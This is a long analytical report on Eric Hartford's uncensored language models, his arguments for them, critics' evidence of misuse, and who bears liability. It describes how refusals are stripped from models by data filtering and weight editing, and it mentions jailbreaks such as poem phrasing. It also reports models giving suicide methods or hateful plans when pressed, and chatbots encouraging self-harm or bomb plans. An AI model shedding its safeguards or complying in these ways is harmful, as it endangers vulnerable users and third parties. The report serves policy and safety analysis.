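# Eric Hartford's Uncensored AI Models: The Safety Criticisms and His Replies

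## What Hartford released and why

Eric Hartford is a software developer, formerly at Microsoft, who makes what he calls uncensored models, language models that answer almost anything a user asks. In May 2023, when several of them were already free to download, he published the essay *Uncensored Models*, explaining how he had made them and why he thought they should exist. His later Dolphin series spread widely. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) identified applications running on uncensored models and traced 30% of those applications to Dolphin. Critics argue that such models make misuse easier and that blaming the user afterwards is not enough. Some also question whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models at all.

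### How open models learned to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue a text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions, since both are plausible continuations. To get something that behaves like ChatGPT, a developer fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here the examples are questions paired with good answers, and the result is an instruct model. Developers sometimes publish both. Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, released a base model and a chat model for each size of its Qwen1.5 series.

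Most instruct models also go through safety tuning, which teaches them to refuse or redirect harmful requests. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) links this practice to the size of modern training sets, some of which exceed two trillion tokens (word fragments). That much text is hard to clean of unsafe language before training, so developers add safeguards afterwards. Hartford usually calls the result "alignment". Safety tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further fine-tuning can weaken its effect. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and do that fine-tuning.

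The open instruct models of early 2023 learned many of their refusals from ChatGPT. The groups behind Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM each started with a base model such as Meta's LLaMA and trained it on a large set of questions and answers, usually collected by putting the questions to ChatGPT and saving its replies. OpenAI had safety-tuned ChatGPT, so some of the replies were refusals, and a model trained on refusals learns when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford gives an example from the WizardLM data. The prompt asks the model to play a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The recorded answer is a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal or unethical. The example is well chosen because the request is a word game, which WizardLM's developers are unlikely to have decided their model should refuse.

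Hartford removed the refusals from the training data, along with answers he judged biased. He then trained a base model on the rest, following the original developers' procedure.

The resulting models refuse much less, but they can still refuse. Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, warns on the model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a download) for a later version, *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b*, that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs" and that no model is therefore "truly uncensored". *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) indicates that filtering the data weakened the tendency to refuse without erasing it. The paper took several Dolphin models that showed almost no sign of refusing and gave them a written instruction to be safe, which brought out a faint internal difference between harmful and harmless requests. It then strengthened that difference in the weights and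 removed the instruction. Refusals of harmful requests rose substantially, reaching 100% in the Dolphin model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

Biased answers are harder to filter out than refusals. A reader commenting on the essay wrote that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford would know that an answer is biased, and whether he would just be giving the model his own bias instead. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, but calling an answer biased requires a view of what the unbiased answer would have been. Hartford's case rests on letting other people choose a model's values, and by filtering out answers he considers biased, he makes some of that choice for them.

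### The essay's four arguments

Hartford writes that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and he calls it "unarguably a good thing" that popular public chat services resist dangerous questions. He says spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine is "not a worthy goal". Refusals also protect the company that runs the service, legally and politically. He accepts refusals in a public chatbot but objects to them in the instruct model that other people download and build on. A few months later, he told 404 Media for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI* that "I do not oppose alignment", and said it belongs with whoever provides the service.

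Hartford first argues that ChatGPT's answers follow American popular culture and American law and lean liberal and progressive, and that open models trained on those answers inherit the same outlook. Other countries, and factions within each country, hold different values, and he sees no "one true correct alignment" that would settle their differences. Even if one existed, he adds, there would be no reason for it to be OpenAI's. He concludes that every demographic and interest group deserves its own model, and he names Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims.

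The premise about political lean is an impression that the essay doesn't support with measurements. The conclusion could hold without it, since a centrist American model would still reflect American culture. But the argument supports having many models with different values, and a Christian model and a Muslim model would each refuse some requests. Hartford argues for a model that refuses almost nothing only in his fourth argument.

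After the essay came out, Hartford asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rebut it, and he published the exchange as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. One point in the rebuttal was that a principle covering "every" interest group also covers hate groups. He then asked for a defence of the essay, and GPT-4 generated one arguing that extremists should be left to law enforcement and that restricting the tool could suppress free speech. Hartford wrote that both sides had validity and that his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct". He did not say which of the points in GPT-4's defence he would make himself, so this report attributes them to GPT-4.

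The second argument is that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, as those in *Game of Thrones* do, but many aligned models will not help write them. Erotic role play is legal, whether or not people approve of it. Hartford also defends curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how a bomb works differs from building one and that the knowledge itself is not illegal. The fiction case is the easiest to accept, because refusing hinders the writer and prevents very little harm. He defends answering the bomb question even though he thinks a public service should refuse it. Those positions are consistent if what matters is who runs the model and for whom, but the argument is not enough on its own, because the curious reader and the bomb-maker type the same question.

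Hartford's third reason is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want". His toaster toasts when he wants, he writes, and he sees no reason why a program on his own machine should be able to refuse to answer him. He also lists a knife and a car, examples he returns to when he assigns responsibility to the user. This is a strong argument for letting people alter and run a model in private, but a weaker one for publishing the altered model for strangers, which is what most critics object to.

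The fourth argument, which he calls composability, is technical. He says that anyone who wants to give a model their own values must start from an instruct model that has none. The first argument lacked this step. If he is right, the uncensored model is a component to which the Catholic charity and the Planned Parenthood clinic (his examples to 404 Media) can each add what they need. *Turning the Spell Around* supports part of this argument, since the researchers added refusals to Dolphin models without harming their usefulness. But they used the same technique to strengthen refusals in models that already had safety tuning. An uncensored starting point is therefore convenient for some purposes, chiefly for people who want fewer refusals than the original developer chose, but not strictly necessary for adding values.

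### From WizardLM to Dolphin and after

The models in the essay were versions of WizardLM with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and one version of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna. Their stated purpose matches the fourth argument. According to the model card for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* from QuixiAI, as Hartford's group is now called, the aim was a model without built-in alignment, so that alignment "of any sort" could be added separately.

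Dolphin was a larger project. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4's worked explanations, and Hartford suspected that Microsoft would not release the training data. In his announcement, *Dolphin*, he reports that he and a group of open-source engineers recreated the data with about one million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5. They then filtered out refusals, avoidance and bias, and invited users to add a "personalized alignment" on top.

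On August 30, 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source AI developers, including Hartford. In the announcement, *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) stressed that these were grants, not investments, and listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work that advance the field. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm paid for Dolphin's computing and had no control over the project.

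By the spring of 2024 he was working at Abacus AI, a San Francisco company, which released Liberated Qwen with him. Hartford changed his method for this model, building a set of 6,000 synthetic conversations that teach it to obey the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes for a model. This makes composability more practical, since an operator can set the rules in plain language without further training. On the card for *Liberated-Qwen1.5-7B*, he states that the data contains no guardrails and advises operators to add an alignment layer before offering the model as a service.

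Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned the best-known recent Dolphin model. According to Garcia and colleagues, the company asked Dolphin's creator for an uncensored version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. They give the resulting model's reported refusal rate as 2.2%. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) dates the release to July 9, 2025, and FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* describes the model as the new default for all Venice users.

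It is unclear how much of Dolphin is still Hartford's own work. Quixi AI sends visitors who want Dolphin to a different account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The people behind Dolphin were still releasing models in 2026, including an uncensored one for role play at Venice. Garcia and colleagues credit those releases to Dolphin's creator, but criticism of a 2026 Dolphin model may not apply to anything Hartford did.

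Hartford's recent writing is mostly about other things. The newest post on his blog as of mid-May 2026, *The With Programming Language* (2026), introduces a language he is building, and one from January is a guide to training models on AMD chips. He last returned to the subject at length in October 2025, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which attacked a US government evaluation of the Chinese company's models as protectionism presented as security research. He restated his belief in "user freedom, and composable alignment", and told developers to filter requests and answers with a separate guard model rather than rely solely on a model's own guardrails.

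Hartford's releases have changed more than his stated views. As chief scientist of a company called LazarusAI, he made a family of models that came out in March 2026, according to the date on Featherless AI's *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B* (2026). They are retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which tends to evade questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square or Xinjiang, or to give the Chinese government's account. The model card for Lazarus-Ai's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B* reports that retraining cut the rate of such answers from 84.2% to 4.1% on an ideological bias benchmark. The training also rewards the model for refusing "genuinely harmful, non-political requests".

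This differs from Hartford's 2023 method. He began with a model that already had values in it, changed one group of them and deliberately kept another, which is inconsistent with the strict form of the fourth argument. He also came closer to answering the reader who had asked about bias. The model card names a target, "International Institutional Consensus", warns that the model may overcorrect toward Western framing, and acknowledges that "all alignment choices involve values". Lazarus-Ai offers a separate model called UnCut, which has no policy guardrails, to "trusted enterprise and government partners", whereas in 2023 Hartford released his least restricted models to everyone. The company gives no reason for the narrower access, and commercial motives would explain it as well as caution would.

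### The critics

Few critics have addressed Hartford himself. The clearest exception is 404 Media, whose reporter questioned him in 2023, tested two of his models and printed his replies. Some readers also objected under the essay; one mocked him for citing Fox News and said the talk of justice was cover for wanting erotic role play. By the time of the GPT-4 exchange, Hartford was complaining of "shrill demagoguery" from his human opponents. Christopher Mims named him and quoted the essay in a Wall Street Journal column about the wider movement, which Jonathan Low reposted as *Uncensored AIs Provide Anti-Woke Training Data Whether True Or Not* (2024). *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites both the essay and a Dolphin model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveys more than 8,000 uncensored models from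 many makers. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) covered altered models in general and called them both useful and dangerous. Jack Clark (2023), a policy writer and co-founder of Anthropic, focused on the funder. He read the Andreessen Horowitz grants as a move in a "larger culture war" between people who want central control of AI for safety's sake and people who think it safer to spread the technology widely.

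## Do uncensored models make misuse easier, or was the harm already available?

The simplest criticism of uncensored models is that they help people do harm. GPT-4 listed it first when Hartford asked for a rebuttal of his essay, giving misinformation, incitement to violence and harassment as examples. Critics usually state this as a conclusion. Spelled out, the argument needs three steps:

1. A refusal costs a would-be wrongdoer time or skill, because they have to look elsewhere or find a wording that gets past it.
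2. An uncensored model removes that cost.
3. When the cost falls, more people attempt harm, or more of those who attempt it succeed.

Misusing a mainstream chatbot may already take little effort. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, users can get past a mainstream chatbot's refusals with tricks such as phrasing the request as a poem, and people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite the guardrails. There is good evidence that uncensored models make misuse even easier. Evidence that more harm follows is much harder to find, partly because people run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they ask.

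### What the models answered

The New York Times tested Hartford's WizardLM-Uncensored in 2023 (Thompson, 2023, *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*). The model declined some prompts, including one about building a bomb, but it offered methods of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts.

A reporter at 404 Media put three questions to a small Dolphin model running locally and to ChatGPT, which refused all of them. When the reporter asked about suicide, Dolphin first gave a warning and a hotline number, and described methods only when the reporter insisted. When the reporter asked for a plan to round up Jews in the United States, Dolphin explained what was wrong with the question, then offered some ideas when pressed. The third question was why some races have lower IQs. Dolphin answered that research does not support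 the claim, while WizardLM-7B-Uncensored called the subject controversial and then answered that there was "some evidence" for it.

Dolphin still objected to the worst requests, but one more message was enough to get past the objection. Neither outlet reported entering the same questions into a search engine, so their reports don't show how much the answers added to what was already online.

Sokhansanj measured the difference more systematically in 2025, testing a selection of uncensored models and five safety-tuned ones on prompts about election disinformation, crime, harassment and similar subjects. The uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, against 18.8% for the safety-tuned ones. An AI model graded the answers, with some checking by hand. A vague answer with no practical guidance still counted as compliance, so the share of useful answers is probably lower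 than 74.1%. However, the prompts were single-turn, so the test could have undercounted compliance by models that comply only when pressed, like the Dolphin model that 404 Media tested.

### Already available, but where?

Defenders of uncensored models reply that the harm was available anyway. They may mean that the information was already in the base model, that a search engine would have supplied it, or that other uncensored models exist.

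To test these replies, we can use the framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk of deliberate misuse that the models add beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then assesses how much of that risk already exists and what already defends against it. The analyst then assesses how much risk the model adds, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete.

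The marginal risk of an uncensored model depends heavily on what it is compared with, and Hartford compares his with the base model. He told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model" and that he was only separating alignment from instruction training. For the WizardLM models this is largely right. He removed examples from the training data and added none, so his changes could not have taught the model a new fact about explosives. But it is hard to get answers from a base model, and instruction training makes it easy. A fairer baseline is the ordinary WizardLM, which already followed instructions but refused some of them. The uncensored version is more willing to answer than that model, which is what the critics object to.

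Hartford's reply applies less well to Dolphin, because its training added several million answers from OpenAI's models. Those models would presumably have refused the most dangerous questions, so Dolphin probably learned general skills from them more than dangerous facts.

Bindu Reddy, who was chief executive of Abacus AI when Hartford worked there, compared chatbots to search engines in the Wall Street Journal column that Low reposted. She argued that a consumer chatbot should be willing to address any query that Google can answer, partly because one that avoids controversial subjects will struggle to compete with Google. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool that strips refusals from open-weight models, also compared AI to a search engine when he spoke to NPR.

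Hartford does not make this argument in his essay or in his comments to 404 Media. He comes closest in the essay when he writes that "the knowledge itself is not illegal", but that is a point about the law, not about how easy the knowledge is to find. Reddy's conclusion also goes further than Hartford's, since Hartford thinks popular public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions.

The search-engine reply works well for plain facts. Kapoor and colleagues argue, for example, that a language model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. They also cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. In an October 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Bommasani still saw little evidence of marginal risk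 in biology, but said researchers were watching newer models.

The reply is weaker when the user wants the model to make something. A search engine can find advice on phishing, but it won't write a convincing email to a particular accountant. Image generators show that a new tool can add a lot of risk even when an older tool for the same harm exists. People could already fake sexual images of others in Photoshop, yet Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because users can tune a model to depict a specific person and non-experts can then use it. Bommasani told Tech Brew that the evidence was "incredibly comprehensive" for such images and for child sexual abuse material. Hartford makes language models, so this isn't evidence against his work.

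The remaining reply, that other uncensored models exist, had some merit even in May 2023. Someone had already worked on uncensoring Vicuna, and Hartford adapted their script for WizardLM. He has not put the reply in quite this form, although he told Thompson that nobody could stop such models. By 2026 there were thousands, and one more adds almost nothing unless it is more capable or easier to use than the rest. But every developer can say this about their own release, and there are thousands of models because each developer released theirs. The reply is a reason to think the latest release matters little, but the whole collection could still be harmful.

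### Cost, tailored help and encouragement

All three replies are strongest when the harm is a piece of information. But a fraudster who can already write a scam email saves days of work with a model that writes five hundred of them, even if he learns nothing from it. Sokhansanj describes a demonstration in which researchers developed ransomware by generating basic malware with an uncensored model and then refining it with a more capable, safety-tuned one. The uncensored model could be less capable at programming because it only had to produce a first draft.

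A chatbot can also tailor its help in ways a web page can't, by answering follow-up questions, explaining why an attempt failed and adapting a general method to the user's situation. Safety-tuned models do this too, but an uncensored model also does it for requests they would refuse.

Yannic Kilcher, co-founder of a loosely moderated chatbot called Open Assistant, made a different argument to Thompson. He said that ten thousand fake news articles on a hard drive hurt nobody until someone distributes them. Social media platforms can limit what reaches a mass audience, which is an existing defence in the terms of Kapoor and colleagues. That defence works reasonably well against disinformation, but it doesn't protect the person who asked Dolphin about suicide, who could be harmed without the answer reaching anyone else.

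Models can also do harm by encouraging users, which has little to do with information. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research group supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that this worried him more than the instructions did. Some of the models he had seen cheerfully praised the user's idea of making a bomb, and he was concerned about the effect on someone with no other social contact. A base model or a list of search results would not normally do this, so the usual replies don't address it.

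Hunter was describing abliterated models, whose makers edit the weights to remove refusals, whereas Hartford trained his 2023 models on filtered data. The 2023 Dolphin first responded to the suicide question with a warning. NPR notes that some parents have also accused safety-tuned chatbots of encouraging children to harm themselves. How much uncensoring adds to this danger is unknown, and demonstrations can't measure it.

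### What people build with them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by researchers at 10a Labs, examines what developers do with uncensored models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the results. They identified 3,471 original uncensored models, with an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per model, compressed or converted to run more easily on ordinary computers. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. They classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

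That figure is rough. An AI classifier assigned the labels in a single pass, and nobody checked them against human judgements or measured the error rate. The malicious category includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of legal material. The researchers called the other 75% ambiguous and reported no harmless category. They counted only nine dedicated malware generators. A GitHub page also shows only that someone wrote a program. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total (a star is roughly a bookmark), or seven each on average, so most of them probably have few users.

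Dolphin's 30% share is 499 applications. The researchers attribute it mainly to convenience, because Ollama, a program for running models locally, includes Dolphin in its registry and lets a developer add it with a single command. They don't report what share of the Dolphin applications were malicious, and the overall 25% may not apply to this group. They describe one developer who built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a Dolphin model.

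The growth in applications is better evidence for the critics. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, when Ollama was maturing, before Heretic sharply increased the supply of uncensored models that November. The timing suggests that the effort of getting a model running had been holding developers back, as the argument about effort would predict, although it presumably held back harmless projects too. Developers also favoured the model that was easy to install over thousands of others, which weakens the reply that other models exist.

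*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues, looked more directly at crime. The researchers traced the links between models and training sets on Hugging Face and identified 11,598 uncensored models. They found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub applications that used such models, some of which supported sexual role play involving children. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced forum members were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT, a commercial chatbot for criminals, which is a direct example of uncensored models making crime cheaper.

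The headline number is less informative because it includes base models that never had safety tuning. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, accounts for more than 19 million downloads. Lin and colleagues also list erotic role play and storytelling among "cybercriminal activities", although much of this content is legal and Hartford's essay defends it.

According to a Reuters story that Carrier Management carried in January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days observing open-weight models that people were running through Ollama on computers reachable from the internet. In hundreds of cases, someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. The companies could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Because the sample mixes ordinary open-weight models with uncensored ones, the 7.5% is not comparable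 with 10a Labs' 25%.

Reports of individual misuse remain anecdotal. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bomb attack with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls. It does not report whether the models helped either person. It also mentions lawful users, including security researchers and police who might simulate a terrorist attack.

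### Whether the help makes a difference

The best evidence on whether AI help leads to success comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

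This supports the search-engine reply, because the comparison group had a search engine. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests people found hands-on technique easier to learn by watching than by reading.

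The trial may be a reasonable guide to what a novice could gain from an uncensored model, although it did not test any or measure what happens when refusals disappear. NPR cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so by late 2026 the strongest open-weight models should roughly match what the participants used. Many uncensored models are much smaller. The result is less relevant to skilled users and to crimes that need no laboratory.

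In cybercrime, a model can do much of the work itself, and an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open-weight models as low for one part of cybercrime, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open-weight model, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same tools.

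That assessment is now old. By May 2026, according to NPR, the most advanced closed models were getting good at both finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Security researchers thought companies using closed models to find and patch their own flaws might still have an advantage over attackers using open-weight models.

Making a known type of attack cheaper can add risk, because attackers can then try more targets. If open-weight models make attacks cheaper, that supports the critics' argument about cost over the reply that the harm was already available. But it would count against uncensoring in particular only if safety-tuned models would have refused to help.

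## Who answers for what an uncensored model is used to do?

An uncensored model may make a crime easier, but Hartford holds the person who commits it responsible. At the end of his essay, he tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. On the card for QuixiAI's *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored*, he adds a gun to the list and warns that publishing anything the model generates "is the same as publishing it yourself". Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury later used stronger wording in the card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, calling the model "an extension of your will" and the user the "creator and originator" of its content.

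### What follows from blaming the user

Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner is to blame for the fraud, and few critics, if any, seem to disagree. But the warning works as a defence of releasing the models only if nobody else shares the blame, or if the developer need not take precautions.

Neither conclusion follows. Blaming one person for a harm doesn't clear everyone else. If a shopkeeper sells petrol to a man who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house, both are to blame for the fire. Even when only one person is to blame, others can have good reason to take precautions. We expect a bank to lock its vault, for example, even though only the burglar is to blame for a burglary.

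Hartford tells users that they cannot blame the model, but he does not discuss whether a victim could blame the developer who released it. His position differs from the shopkeeper's, because he can expect some people to misuse a model they download but doesn't know which ones. Manufacturers of dangerous objects are in much the same position, so his comparison is worth examining.

### Knives, cars, guns and lighters

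Almost anyone can buy a kitchen knife, and nobody expects its maker to design one that cannot stab. Cars, by contrast, require licensed drivers and must meet government safety standards, and a manufacturer can be liable when a defect kills someone. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, quotes four former US public servants who compare today's AI with cars before regulators made seat belts compulsory.

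Of Hartford's comparisons, the gun supports his argument best. Since 2005, US law has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, though not from every claim about a defect. But Congress had to pass a statute to create that protection, which would have been unnecessary if the user's guilt automatically cleared the maker. The lighter is the weakest comparison for him, because since 1994 US regulators have required disposable lighters to be hard for young children to operate. That requirement makes lighters slightly more annoying for every adult, much as refusals make a model more annoying to use.

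The four objects get different treatment because they differ in how much harm they do and in how much precautions limit their users. A knife that couldn't cut a person couldn't cut meat either. Hartford can make a similar argument about a model that won't help a novelist write a murderer. But unlike a knife, a model can refuse one request and answer the next, so the precaution limits ordinary users less. It still limits them somewhat, as WizardLM showed when it refused to help with a spy's word puzzle.

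### A tool that gives advice

Unlike a knife or a lighter, a model also talks to its user. The card for dphn's *Dolphin 2.2 70B* advertises a model that can "give you personal advice and will care about your feelings", after extra training on long conversations. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told NPR that criminals use AI models because models are tools. That seems right when a fraudster already has a plan and wants an email written, but it is less convincing when the conversation changes what the user intends to do. Hunter had this worry about models that praise a plan to build a bomb.

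A person who encourages harm can share the blame for it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, discuss a Massachusetts woman who pressured her boyfriend to kill himself and told him to go through with it when he hesitated. He died, and the courts found her guilty of involuntary manslaughter. Henderson and colleagues doubt that other courts would readily extend this ruling to words from an AI system, which has no intentions. But someone still decided how to train the system and whether to release it.

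The person harmed may also be the user. Henderson and colleagues cite a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot, which his widow said had encouraged him. Telling users they are responsible for what they do with the output helps little in such a case, because it makes the victim responsible.

### Publishing the output

Hartford's rule about publishing fits with what Kilcher told Thompson, that the harm comes from distributing falsehoods rather than creating them. If that is right, the person who posts a fake article is responsible for it.

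Kilcher's own work shows a difficulty, because releasing a model is also a kind of distribution. In 2022 he fine-tuned a model, GPT-4chan, on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech, and had it post there automatically. According to Harris, Hugging Face eventually took the model down, but only after more than 1,500 downloads. Kilcher distributed the automatic posts himself, but each download gave somebody else the means to produce more.

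The rule also works better for some requests than others. Henderson and colleagues imagine several prompts about a man named Brian Lee. A user who asks for a story about Lee committing a robbery, then passes it off as fact, is plainly the one spreading a falsehood. But if a user asks for information about Lee, gets an invented robbery in reply, and repeats it believing it is true, it is hard to call that user its "creator and originator". US defamation law generally requires some degree of fault, so the user may escape liability, and the developer may too, which would leave nobody liable.

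A Munich court placed responsibility on the company running an AI service. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court had issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own content.

### What GPT-4 argued for each side

Hartford first asked GPT-4 to explain "why the author is wrong". The best point about responsibility in its rebuttal was that an AI system can affect society in ways a toaster can't, so the owner's wishes cannot be the only consideration and somebody has to be accountable. The rebuttal did not specify who, or how. Another of its points was that an obedient model is not necessarily accurate.

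He then asked GPT-4 for arguments in favour of the essay. Its strongest was that societies don't ban driving just because some people drive dangerously. They set rules and punish those who break them, and GPT-4 recommended the same for AI, along with educating users. This is a good argument against banning uncensored models but a weaker one against precautions, because speed limits and driving tests apply before anyone crashes. Punishment also requires catching the offender, which is harder when the model runs on a private computer.

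GPT-4 wrote both sides of the exchange, and Hartford declared his own side the winner. Because he asked GPT-4 to argue each case in turn, the exchange is not evidence of which one it would have chosen if asked to judge.

### The alignment layer

Hartford's other answer, given to 404 Media, is that whoever hosts the service should choose its restrictions, not whoever trains the instruct model. In the card for *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, Hartford and Fernandes warn that the model will comply with "even unethical" requests and advise operators to add an alignment layer first, as the Liberated Qwen card also does.

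The layer can be as simple as a system prompt. The Dolphin 3.0 card gives the example of a coding assistant told to write only in Go, even if a user asks for Python.

Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework helper on Dolphin. It instructs the model to stick to schoolwork and adds a filter that responds to any mention of self-harm, such as a question about suicide methods, with a helpline number. This layer protects the student, and it protects the company from a lawsuit and a scandal. It also gives outsiders some protection, because the company can block a student who asks how to hurt a classmate.

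If the student downloads the same model at home and leaves the layer off, the student's privacy and freedom to ask are well protected, which are real benefits for most adults, but nobody is protecting the student in a crisis, or the classmate. The 404 Media reporter, who also ran Dolphin locally, got suicide methods after insisting.

An alignment layer restrains a user only when someone else controls it. It suits Hartford's Catholic charity, which wants to set rules for its own service, but it doesn't stop a private user who intends harm, because he would have to install it himself. A company can also skip the layer. Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2 comes with the very permissive MIT licence, which does not require anyone to follow the advice to add one.

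### Harris's case for developer liability

David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta and teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the law to put more responsibility on developers. His argument, which is about open-weight models generally and does not name Hartford, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers who publish a model's weights can foresee that some people will misuse it.
2. Once it is out, they cannot monitor what people do with it on their own hardware, limit how much they generate, or recall it.
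3. It is "unclear at best" whether anyone is liable for the resulting harm.
4. Companies therefore earn money from these models while everyone else bears the risk.

He concludes that developers should be liable for negligence and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and that sites hosting the models should bear some liability too. He mentions a student who installed an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers about bombs and mass killing.

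Hartford could hardly deny that he foresaw misuse, since he warned about it in writing. But if foreseeing misuse were enough to make a developer responsible, knife makers would be responsible for stabbings. Harris's argument is stronger if it also requires that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. The obvious candidate is keeping the refusals that Hartford removed, though he would reply that removing them was the point. Another is restricting access, as LazarusAI later did with its UnCut model.

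Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that developers still have a duty to take care when they give software away. Developers sometimes assume that giving it away should protect them, which Choi compares to a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. In practice, however, a lawsuit worries a company with money more than a hobbyist without any, and Henderson and colleagues expect plaintiffs to go after companies with assets.

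### US law on harmful AI speech

Henderson and colleagues examined defamation, speech that assists crime, and wrongful death, and found obstacles to holding a developer liable in each. US courts often hold makers of defective products liable without proof of fault, but they generally require more when words caused the injury. One court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for depicting a deadly species as edible.

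Assisting crime is the most relevant category. In *Rice v. Paladin*, a 1997 case about a manual for contract killers, an appeals court held that the First Amendment would not protect a publisher whose specific purpose was to help murderers. The publisher had conceded that it intended to assist criminals, which almost no publisher would do. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hold social media companies liable for an ISIS attack merely because they knew ISIS used their platforms. Henderson and colleagues infer that general knowledge that a model gives dangerous advice is probably not enough for liability.

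Henderson and colleagues think someone who fine-tunes a model for an explicitly harmful purpose could be liable, if a plaintiff or prosecutor can prove the intent. Hartford's stated purposes, such as fiction and customisable values, are far from explicitly harmful. A claim based on negligence is more plausible. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the more a third party modifies a system, the more sense it makes to hold that party liable. This could move responsibility from Meta to Hartford when he retrains LLaMA, and from Hartford to a fraudster who retrains Dolphin.

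They also propose judging AI speech by an objective standard. Developers that followed standard practices for reducing the risk of false speech would have a safe harbour from liability for it. The proposal covers falsehoods and does not address refusals. If lawmakers extended it to dangerous instructions, a developer who had deliberately removed a standard safeguard would have trouble claiming the safe harbour.

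### Laws and rulings of 2025 and 2026

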